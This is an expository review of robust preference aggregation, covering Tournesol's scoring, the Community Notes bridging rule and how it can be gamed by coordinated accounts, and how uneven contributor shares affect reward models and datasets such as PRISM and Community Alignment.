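Tournesol calculates each person's scores separately, using an extended Bradley–Terry model that takes account of how far the person moved the slider. The slider runs from −10 to 10. If a person's scores for two videos differ by *d*, the model expects the slider to be this far from the middle:

$$10\left(\coth d - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a slider position of about 3, and a difference of 5 to about 8. The software also estimates how uncertain each score is and gives uncertain scores less weight in the final result.

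One person's scores aren't directly comparable with another's. Someone who compares only excellent documentaries may give a good one a low score, while someone who compares mostly poor videos may give it a high one. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) propose comparing two people on the videos that both have scored, then stretching and shifting one person's scores to match the other's. Tournesol uses a version of this method in which 100 users set the scale for everyone else. These are the users who have compared the most videos among those with a trust score of at least 0.1.

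The software then shifts all scores by the same amount because volunteers mostly choose good videos to rate. An unrated video has a score of zero, and Tournesol assumes that about 15% of rated videos deserve a score below zero. The operators chose this percentage by judgement.

### Why a recommendation takes three votes

Ordinary averages are unsafe when most videos have few raters. As Allouah and colleagues point out, if only one person has scored a video, the mean and the median both equal that person's score, however extreme it is. The paper instead chooses the score *z* that minimises

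$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter *n*'s score. The first term pulls the result towards zero. Each voter pulls it towards their own score with a fixed force, so a lone voter can move it by at most *L*, even by giving a score of a million. With many voters the pull towards zero hardly matters and the result is close to the median.

Tournesol sets *L* to 0.1 and multiplies each person's influence by their voting right. Two people with full voting rights can therefore raise a video's score to at most 0.2, which appears as 19.6 on the public scale. The site doesn't recommend videos that score below 20, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that a recommendation needs at least three contributors.

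The same limit stops fake accounts that act alone. If no trusted person has rated a video, untrusted accounts share two votes, so even thousands of them cannot bring its score to 20. If one trusted accomplice also rates the video, the allowance rises to 2.1 votes and two fake accounts get a full vote each. These three votes can raise the score as high as 28.7. A recommendation needs three contributors, but the limit doesn't guarantee that they are three different people.

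Tournesol also favours videos that few people dislike. It aims for roughly the 20th percentile of scores rather than the median, so about 80% of the voting weight is above the video's final score. Suppose ten people give one video 0.5 each, while seven give another video 2 and three give it −2. The second video has the higher median (2 against 0.5), but the first has the higher 20th percentile (0.5 against −2). When Hoang and colleagues varied the percentile for 484 heavily compared videos, those that fell furthest in the ranking were political or about divisive topics such as eating meat. Valuable videos that anger a minority will therefore tend to rank below pleasant, uncontroversial ones.

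### Thirty simulated users and ten thousand real ones

Hoang and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 simulated users and 50 simulated videos, repeating each test 100 times. Hostile users scored videos the opposite way from honest ones. The computed scores correlated more strongly with the true scores as the share of honest users rose. With a tight limit on each person's influence, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were hostile. A looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were honest, so the best setting depends on how many attackers a project expects.

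The simulation generously assumes that everyone with a trusted email address is honest and that honest users largely agree about which videos are good. It therefore doesn't test what happens if an attacker works at a trusted institution or if honest users are evenly split.

On the real site, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos by September 2024. The procedure can therefore run at that size, although each update took 40 minutes. Hoang and colleagues didn't check the scores against any outside judgement, so it's unclear how good the scores are. They report only that several active users noticed a significant improvement. They prove limits for individual steps but say they have no guarantee for the whole procedure.

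### Who sets the scale and who gets a full vote

The 100 people who set the scale are about 1% of Tournesol's active users. Their power is limited because rescaling keeps the order of each person's own ranking, though it changes how strongly that person's likes and dislikes count against other people's. Tournesol relies on so few people because less active users have too few videos in common and the site runs on one small server.

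However, this group is fairly easy to join. A newcomer reaches a trust score of 0.1 with one vouch from a fully trusted person who has vouched for no more than three people. After that, the newcomer only has to compare more videos than others. Choosing the 100 at random from everyone with enough comparisons would make it harder to get in by sheer effort and make the members more typical.

The email rule has a larger effect on who is heard. In the example above, a person with an address at a trusted institution has about 17 times the voting weight of a person without one. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) gave a Swiss technical university, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders as examples of trusted domains, and admitted that the rule "excludes most potential contributors". Vouching lets in more people, but every chain of vouches starts with someone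 who has a trusted address, so trust is likely to reach that person's colleagues and friends first.

Private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders can't audit them. That is a reasonable precaution, but privacy matters most to people who recommend a video that criticises their employer or government. If the ten trusted people in the example had rated privately, they would have five votes between them, and the allowance for untrusted accounts would be 2.5. Untrusted accounts' share of the vote would rise from 23% to 33%, so people who need privacy would lose influence to unverified accounts.

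### How Community Notes rewards agreement across a divide

Tournesol's trust rules do little to stop a large group of real people who all think alike. Community Notes deals with this problem directly. Its contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts on X, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the pilot version, first set out the rule that decides which notes everyone can see. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues give the formula for the rating that person *u* is likely to give note *n*:

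$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the person's tendency to rate notes favourably, and $i_n$ is the term specific to the note. The last term multiplies the person's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's slant, $f_n$. It is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

The Community Notes software estimates raters' viewpoints from who tends to rate the same notes alike, without anyone labeling their politics. The resulting axis closely matches the left-right divide. X uses only one such axis to avoid overfitting, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more as the data grow.

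The software also penalises large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the note's own term and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the first penalty is five times as heavy, the software attributes support for a note to a shared viewpoint whenever a shared viewpoint can explain it.

Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and the general mean and the person's term add up to 0.3 for everyone. Two notes receive 70 ratings each, which is about the average:

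| | Left raters who approve | Right raters who approve | Total approvals | Note's own term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 63 of 63 | 0 of 7 | 63 | 0.17 | No |
| Note B | 28 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 56 | 0.43 | Yes |

Without penalties, a note's own term in this example is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.3. This gives (100% + 0%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.2 for note A and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for note B. The penalties reduce these to the values in the table. Note B scores higher despite having seven fewer approvals because both sides like it. If all 70 raters of a note were on the left and all approved, its own term would be only 0.11.

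The formula limits the influence of factions but not of individuals with several accounts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the formula gives every rater equal weight after removing the effect of viewpoint. X tries to keep out fake accounts in other ways, such as requiring contributors to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier.

### Most notes never appear

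The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study which found that 97% of the notes it examined on that subject were entirely accurate. But the rule for showing a note measures whether people accept it, so a true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

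Of the 1.85 million Community Notes written by January 2025, X was showing 7.9%, raters had rejected 4.0%, and the remaining 88.1% were unsettled. Many notes are unsettled because too few people have rated them. In June 2026, 54% of unsettled notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for display, according to Miller and colleagues.

A note also scores lower when few people rate it. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the penalty on the note's own term stays the same however many people rate the note, so a few ratings can't outweigh the penalty. If only 20 people had rated note B, with the same 80% approval on each side, its own term would be about 0.33 and X would not show it.

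Notes can also disappear after they have been shown. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from the period up to mid-2024. X had shown 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status, so only about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. Once a note became visible, it attracted many more ratings. People who shared the writer's viewpoint became more supportive and those with opposing views became more negative, so the early raters' agreement across viewpoints often didn't hold in the larger group.

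Corrections are often slow too. X passes posts to AI note writers once users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post. In June 2026, half of the posts in the largest of these feeds were more than three hours old when they reached the writers. In the smallest, which held the posts with the most requests, half were more than ten hours old. Somebody then had to write a note, and enough people had to rate it. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but a note can't affect the reposts that came before it. Delay would matter much less for a preference dataset, since the people building it can wait weeks for votes.

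### How a group can fake agreement

The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a coordinated group can give its accounts fake viewpoints. If some accounts have rated like left-wingers and others like right-wingers, their joint support for a note looks like agreement between left and right. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, simulated this on X's historical data. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have been enough to lift up to 10.7% over the display threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other defences.

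Those defences include searching for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side. The rating requirement adds little against this attack because the attackers already have accounts on both sides. X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note must collect more ratings.

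After the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of eligible raters for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. They don't report how well the check has worked in practice, and several of them work for X.

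A preference project could easily copy both recalculations. Leaving out the most active voters would show how much its results depend on them, without permanently discarding their work. Assigning some comparisons at random would provide a sample that no group could target.

### Few writers, and one of them a machine

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) counts 227,702 people who had written 1.6 million notes, an average of about seven each. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that from 2024 onwards, the top 1% of authors wrote 36% of the notes rated helpful. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), 20% of raters give roughly 80% of the ratings. On the Zooniverse projects, 10% of volunteers supplied a similar share of the work.

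If a few people write most of the notes, that does less harm than if a few people do most of the rating, because writers can't publish anything without the raters' approval. However, X gives raters a reason to conform. New contributors must rate other people's notes before they can write their own, and they earn that right when their ratings match the final outcome. Someone who sincerely and often disagrees with those outcomes will take longer to qualify.

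Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team run AI programs that propose notes. X's own program has become the largest contributor. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because the program deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. On 42% of the posts that displayed a note, no person had proposed one. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X's software writes a growing share of the notes they rate.

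Li and Bakker, who don't work for X, tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, and the gap was largest among centrists. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later, and the typical one received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a human note.

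To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant but small difference. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as less biased and better sourced. These are raters' opinions, and Li and Bakker didn't have experts check which notes were more accurate.

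### Using the rule to train language models

X already uses Community Notes data to train a language model. Its AI writer includes CN Grok, a version of Grok trained further to write notes that people will find helpful. Another customised version of Grok predicts whether a draft will get enough support from both sides of the divide to be shown, and the program discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. This second model works much like a reward model, except that it predicts whether a note will meet X's rule for support across the divide rather than win a simple majority.

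This use is narrow because CN Grok writes notes and isn't a general chatbot. Miller and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on plain approval rates, so it is unclear how much the rule itself contributes. Other developers would have trouble repeating the work because X forbids them from training foundation models on its content.

A project could instead apply the formula directly to votes on chatbot answers. Unlike reliability weighting, this would still give people with a minority taste, such as a preference for long answers, full weight on questions of fact. With enough votes, the viewpoint part of the formula would capture the disagreement about length, and each answer's own term would capture the shared dislike of false claims.

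Most preference datasets have too few votes for this method. Notes on X receive about 70 ratings on average, whereas MultiPref has four judgements per pair. With so few judgements, the penalty would keep most answers' own terms close to zero.

The formula could also pick out the wrong divide. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more axes might lead X's software to look for agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or tone, which isn't the agreement X wants. For chatbot answers, even a single axis could have this problem. If length divides voters more than politics does, the software would require agreement between people who like short answers and people who like long ones, and a politically slanted answer of medium length could pass. A project would need to check what its main axis represents, for example by reading the answers at each end, before treating a high score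 as broad support.

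## Experiments on what a few dominant contributors do to a trained model

Tournesol and Community Notes limit how far one person or faction can move a result. Ordinary reward-model training instead counts every comparison equally, so someone who casts 4,000 votes has 4,000 times the influence of someone who casts one. No published experiment seems to have trained chatbots on datasets that differ only in how evenly the comparisons are spread among contributors, so the evidence comes from statistical theory, a 2019 study of people who wrote test questions, and recent work on preference data that covers parts of the problem.

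### How 1,000 people can count as 31

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled votes amounts to assuming a single user with the average preferences of the people sampled. If some people vote more than others, each person's weight in that average equals their share of the votes.

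The effective number of contributors summarises how uneven these weights are. If person *i* supplies a share $s_i$ of the data, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

When everyone contributes equally, the effective number of contributors is the number of people. Suppose instead that 20 of 1,000 people supply 80% of the votes and the other 980 supply the rest, with the votes split equally within each group. Each of the 20 has a share of 4%, and each of the others has about 0.02%. The squared shares add up to 0.032, and the effective number is the reciprocal, about 31. In the Japanese part of FineWeb-C, where one of five accounts supplied 99% of the labels, the effective number is 1.02.

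A low effective number makes the population's average preference harder to estimate. Suppose the contributors are a random sample of a population in which half always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. The estimated share who prefer short answers has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 equal contributors, and 17.5 points with an effective number of 31. Even if 60% of the population prefers short answers, the pooled votes have about a one in eight chance of favouring long ones, because they do so whenever nine or fewer of the 20 heavy contributors prefer short answers.

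### When concentration does no harm

More votes from the same people don't solve this problem. For *N* votes in total,

$$\text{variance of the pooled average} = \frac{\tau^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Here τ² measures how much typical answers differ between people, and σ² measures how much one person's votes vary around their own typical answer. If the same 1,000 people cast ten times as many votes in the same proportions, only the second term shrinks.

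If people differ only through random mistakes, as careful people mostly should on questions of fact, τ² is close to zero and the skew hardly matters. On matters of taste, such as length, the first term dominates.

The effective number also doesn't measure bias. If 70% of the 20 heavy contributors prefer long answers but only 40% of the other 980 do, long answers get 64% of the pooled votes, although only 41% of all contributors prefer them. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to favor long answers, against the preference of most contributors, and extra votes would only make it more confident.

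Barreto and colleagues prove a related limit for reward models that can adapt to individual users. Suppose *m* randomly chosen people each label *n* pairs. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average error on the training data and its average error across the population is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

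*W* is the variance of the model's errors within one person's votes, and *B* is the variance of its average error between people. With δ = 0.05, *W* = 0.04, *B* = 0.01 and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.006 if 10,000 people label one pair each. If 100 people label 100 pairs each, the bound is 0.043, and unlimited labels from those 100 people would lower it only to 0.042.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is therefore lowest when each person labels only one pair, though Barreto and colleagues accept that recruiting so many people may be impractical. The bound is a guaranteed maximum, not a measured error. Their proof assumes random recruitment, whereas volunteers decide for themselves whether to take part.

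### Question writers that a model could recognise

The clearest experiments on dominant contributors concern people who wrote examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of three datasets written by paid crowdworkers. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, people wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

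Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. A second experiment tested whether BERT could recognise the five most productive writers from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the top MNLI writers.

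The most important test used writers whose work was missing from the training data. Geva and colleagues removed groups of five people who had written little, trained BERT on everyone else's examples, and compared its accuracy on the missing people's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. The effective numbers in this table are the ranges that the published shares of the top five writers allow:

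| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Effective number | Accuracy without and with the writer's identity | Change on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 9–12 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 8–10 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 31–67 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

The OpenBookQA result is striking because accuracy fell for all five groups. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the smallest group had written only about 44 questions, and a 23-point drop on 44 questions means about ten more wrong answers.

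To check whether some people simply write harder questions, the researchers took each of the top five writers in turn, removed all of that person's examples from training, and then put 10% to 30% back while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had just been hard, a small sample shouldn't have helped so much, so BERT had probably learned the writers' habits. In MNLI the change was marginal.

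Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI did better because its contributions were less skewed and because it was much larger. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Skew alone can't explain the differences between datasets, because CommonsenseQA was at least as concentrated as OpenBookQA, but models trained on it lost less performance on unseen writers. Larger modern models may also depend less on a few writers' habits, because they learn from far more text before this kind of training.

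### Tests on preference models in 2025 and 2026

Someone who votes but writes nothing still leaves a pattern of choices that a model could learn. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict prolific raters' judgements better than other people's. They trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which people had rated English texts for qualities such as politeness or hate speech, then had each algorithm predict ratings they had held back.

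The algorithms did worse for people who often disagreed with others, but not significantly worse for people who had rated fewer texts. This is probably because an algorithm can predict the preferences of someone with common tastes from other people's ratings, even if that person has rated few texts.

This is good news for occasional volunteers with ordinary views, but it is weak evidence about pooled reward models. The algorithms made a separate prediction for each person, while a pooled model gives everyone the same score, and heavy contributors have more influence over it. The result also doesn't cover people with no ratings in the training data, because each person had at least one.

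Spreading the work over more people can also make the trained model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) divided a fixed number of preference pairs among 10 to 100 annotators, then used the resulting reward models on simulated control tasks. Models that used a single network to represent everyone's preferences got worse as the number of annotators grew, while a model that could send different kinds of preference to different sub-networks stayed about as good. With 10 annotators, whose preferences were relatively similar, that model and the closest single-network model performed almost the same.

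That doesn't mean 10 people are better than 100, because the benchmark scores each model against a fixed goal and so counts honest disagreement about the goal as damage. For a chatbot, the extra disagreement may be information the project wants. But a project that recruits more people and then trains one ordinary reward model may get a model that fits the votes less well.

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward model that can use this variety. It learns features from everyone's votes, such as something close to brevity or caution, and then weights them differently for each person. A new user needs to provide only a few comparisons, because the features stay fixed. In experiments with language models, the method's advantage over an ordinary reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. The method needs an identifier for each rater, which many published datasets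 omit.

Weighting annotators differently can also change the trained chatbot. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability weight for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref and trained chatbots on the weighted votes. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test with an AI judge, one model's length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% and another's from 28.8% to 31.8%. These gains don't show that the original data was too concentrated, and like other reliability weighting, the method may favour majority tastes even more.

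### Two datasets that limited each person's share

PRISM and Community Alignment recruited people directly and controlled how much each one contributed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, for six conversations each: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Participants rated the models' replies on a slider. The project also set quotas for 33 countries outside the UK and the US so that countries with many active Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

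The participants held 8,011 conversations. If nobody had held more than six, the effective number of contributors would be at least 1,335, but a few people missed or exceeded their quota.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta allowed much more variation in how much each person contributed to Community Alignment. The most active person completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. But the mean number of comparisons per person, 65, is slightly below the median of 67, whereas a few dominant contributors would have pulled the mean far above the median.

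| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Labellers per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 | 2,215 |

Community Alignment's main advantage is the overlap between its labellers, which lets researchers measure disagreement. PRISM usually has one person per prompt, so a difference between two people's ratings may come from their tastes or from the questions they asked.

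Zhang and colleagues also checked for carelessness in a way that was mostly fair to people with unusual tastes. They told people to follow their own opinions. During training, about 9% of the tasks were attention tests with one relevant answer and several absurd ones. For example, a request for a school essay might produce one essay, a recipe, a joke and an offer to book a cruise. People who failed at least two had to leave. Auditors also read people's explanations of their choices and looked for copied text and signs of AI use. In all, the project removed more than 350 people.

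The audits made the sample less representative. Participants had to write their explanations in English for the auditors, which excluded people in Brazil, France, Italy and India who couldn't. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of participants were men. The balanced subsets correct for age, gender and ethnicity, but not education or politics, and they leave out 39% of the participants.

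Kirk and colleagues tested how well a small group's preferences serve everyone by drawing random groups of 10 to 100 people from their representative samples and choosing the chatbot each group rated highest. Smaller groups more often favored a chatbot that suited the full sample less well. A dataset with an effective number of 31 falls between their groups of 20 and 50.

The make-up of the group mattered too. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose less well for the whole sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people chose at least as well as the mixed groups for the whole sample, but less well for people who weren't white. Even the most popular chatbot would be a person's first choice out of four only 45% of the time. These experiments are good tests of how much it matters who chooses, but the groups chose among finished chatbots and didn't train new ones.

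Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested how the range of answers to choose from affects training. They took PRISM's prompts, had an AI judge choose the answer that best expressed a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained Llama models on these choices. A model trained to favour traditional values beat its untrained version 56% of the time when the judge chose from PRISM's original answers, and 81% of the time when it chose from answers written by a model prompted to vary them. The same judge made the choices and scored the results, so different voters can't explain the improvement. A balanced group of contributors will therefore achieve little if all the answers they compare express the same values.

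Equal contributions also limit what researchers can learn about each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used 200 Community Alignment participants with a median of 225 preference pairs each, and notes that PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person. If an analysis of PRISM finds no stable taste in a participant, that person may not have one, or six conversations may be too few to reveal it. Researchers who want to describe a population should recruit many people for a short time, but they need some participants to stay longer if they want to personalise a chatbot.

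### Repeated prompts in Pick-a-Pic

Data from open websites can be concentrated even if nobody knows who the contributors are. Pick-a-Pic records choices that visitors to a web application made between AI-generated images. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts appear more than 50 times each and together account for 34.9% of its entries. If each entry is one of the dataset's 584,000 choices, about 1,800 prompts account for about 204,000 choices, an average of more than 100 each.

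This suggests that some people used the site heavily but doesn't prove it. One person may have run the same prompt many times, or many people may have copied a popular example. Limiting the entries per prompt would reduce the effect of either on the range of subjects, but it wouldn't limit someone who types a new prompt every time.

Wu and colleagues instead hired 57 contractors, 50 to label and seven to check, and collected 798,090 choices. They know far more about their contributors than Pick-a-Pic's makers do, but the effective number of contributors cannot exceed 57, even if the contractors shared the work equally. In the training data, only one person ranked each group of images.

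The contractors' personal tastes would have had a good deal of effect on close comparisons but little on easy ones. In the test data, where ten people judged each group, labellers agreed 65% of the time on images from two versions of the same generator, Stable Diffusion, and 93% of the time when the newer version was compared with a much weaker generator called GLIDE.

### Caps, equal weights and unseen contributors

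A project can reduce skew by capping the number of votes it uses from each person, or by keeping every vote and giving each person the same total weight. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example cast 100,000 votes, so that the 20 heavy contributors cast 4,000 each and the others about 20 each. The margins of error assume, as before, that people always vote the same way and split evenly:

| Rule | Votes used | Effective number | Margin of error |
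|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts equally | 100,000 | 31 | 17.5 points |
| At most 1,000 votes per person | 40,000 | 78 | 11.1 points |
| At most 200 votes per person | 24,000 | 477 | 4.5 points |
| At most 20 votes per person | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| Equal weight per person | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

A mild cap discards a lot of data for a modest benefit. The cap of 1,000 removes 60% of the votes, but the same 20 people still account for half of the rest. A cap of 200 removes only another 16% of the original votes and makes the effective number six times as large.

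Equal weighting looks better in the table because it uses every vote. Its disadvantage is that one careless click from a one-time visitor counts as much as another person's 4,000 careful comparisons. The most accurate weight for estimating an average is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes from person *i*. If τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.21, someone with 4,000 votes should count about six times as much as someone with one vote, but only 1.3 times as much as someone with 20. This assumes that heavy contributors don't have systematically different tastes. If they do, equal weights are safer.

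Real data gives little guidance on which weighting rule to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the average size of people's inconsistencies in PRISM with equal weight per pair and with equal weight per annotator. The results differed by less than one point on the 100-point scale in every category. But PRISM's annotators contributed nearly equal amounts, and the comparison covered only 44 cases.

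Caps can also discard a lot of useful data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which studied preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, dropped everyone with fewer than 50 judgements, which left 40 people with about 3,750 each. It trained on 20 of these people and used only 100 or 150 pairs from each, to imitate a service that knows little about its users. That left out more than 90% of the pairs available for training. No cap could have raised the effective number of contributors above 20. In a language with one contributor, a cap only makes the dataset smaller.

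Privacy researchers have studied caps more closely, because limiting each user's data makes it easier to hide whether any one person took part. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) shows that the bias from a cap depends on how much users differ, so a project can set a lower cap when users are similar, although that is also when skew does the least harm. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds that the best rule for its problem limits the size of each value according to how many values the user supplied. The nearest equivalent for votes is to give a prolific person's votes less weight instead of deleting some of them.

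Caps are harder to apply when several people contribute to one example, as in OpenAssistant's conversation trees. *It's My Data Too* (2025) points out that a method that keeps as many examples as possible under a cap will favour those with fewer contributors. In its experiments, this bias significantly affected the trained models. Such a method could keep OpenAssistant's short exchanges between two people and drop the long conversations that many people built.

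A cap can also discard skilled work, as it would have done on Space Warps. To avoid this, an alignment project could ask separately whether an answer is accurate and which answer people prefer, then limit each person's weight only on the second question. Both caps and equal weights depend on each account belonging to a different person, so anyone who wants to corrupt the data can gain more influence by opening more accounts.

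Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on people who contributed nothing to its training data. This can reveal whether the model has learned a few people's habits, though it doesn't reduce the skew in the data. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model predicted 64% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out how much that accuracy depends on whether the model was trained on the same people, a project would also need to test it on new votes from the 1,113. The project should average the results by person, or the people with the most votes in the test group will dominate the score.

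The drawback is that the project can't train on the test group's votes, which in this case were 20% of the pairs. Tests of personalised models need several votes from each person, which excludes most casual visitors. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) began with Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 people. It kept people with at least five preference pairs, and then only prompts and answers on which tastes seemed likely to differ. Only 131 people (1%) remained, compared with 723 from PRISM. A test on that 1% gives little evidence of how well a model would suit the other Chatbot Arena users.

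### Who counts as the public

Weights and caps can only rebalance contributions from the people who took part. Dai (2026) discusses this problem in *Who is the public?*, an essay that followed a workshop Dai organised on public feedback for AI. The essay considers three possible publics: people who use a system, people researchers recruit for studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report an experience. Contributors to open projects such as OpenAssistant are closest to the third group, while PRISM and Community Alignment drew on the second.

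Each choice leaves people out. Dai has studied posts by ChatGPT users on Reddit, which show what people chose to talk about in a natural setting. These posts can't represent people who avoid chatbots, though AI may affect them too. One speaker at the workshop presented polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A project that collected votes only from enthusiastic users could have a very high effective number and still miss that difference.

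Recruiting people allows more control, but pay affects who accepts. Dai says a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. Workshop participants were unsure how this changes the sample. Community Alignment's higher rates may have attracted different people, but its makers still struggled to recruit enough older people. Volunteer projects pay nothing, so they depend on people with free time and an interest in AI.

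Projects can partly correct for an unbalanced crowd by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally and 89% of them are men, the share in OpenAssistant's survey. If the project gives men and everyone else half of the total weight each, the effective number of contributors falls from 1,000 to about 390, because 110 people now have half the weight. Those 110 also chose to join a chatbot project, so their preferences may differ from those of women who would never have signed up. Recruiting more women would reduce both problems.
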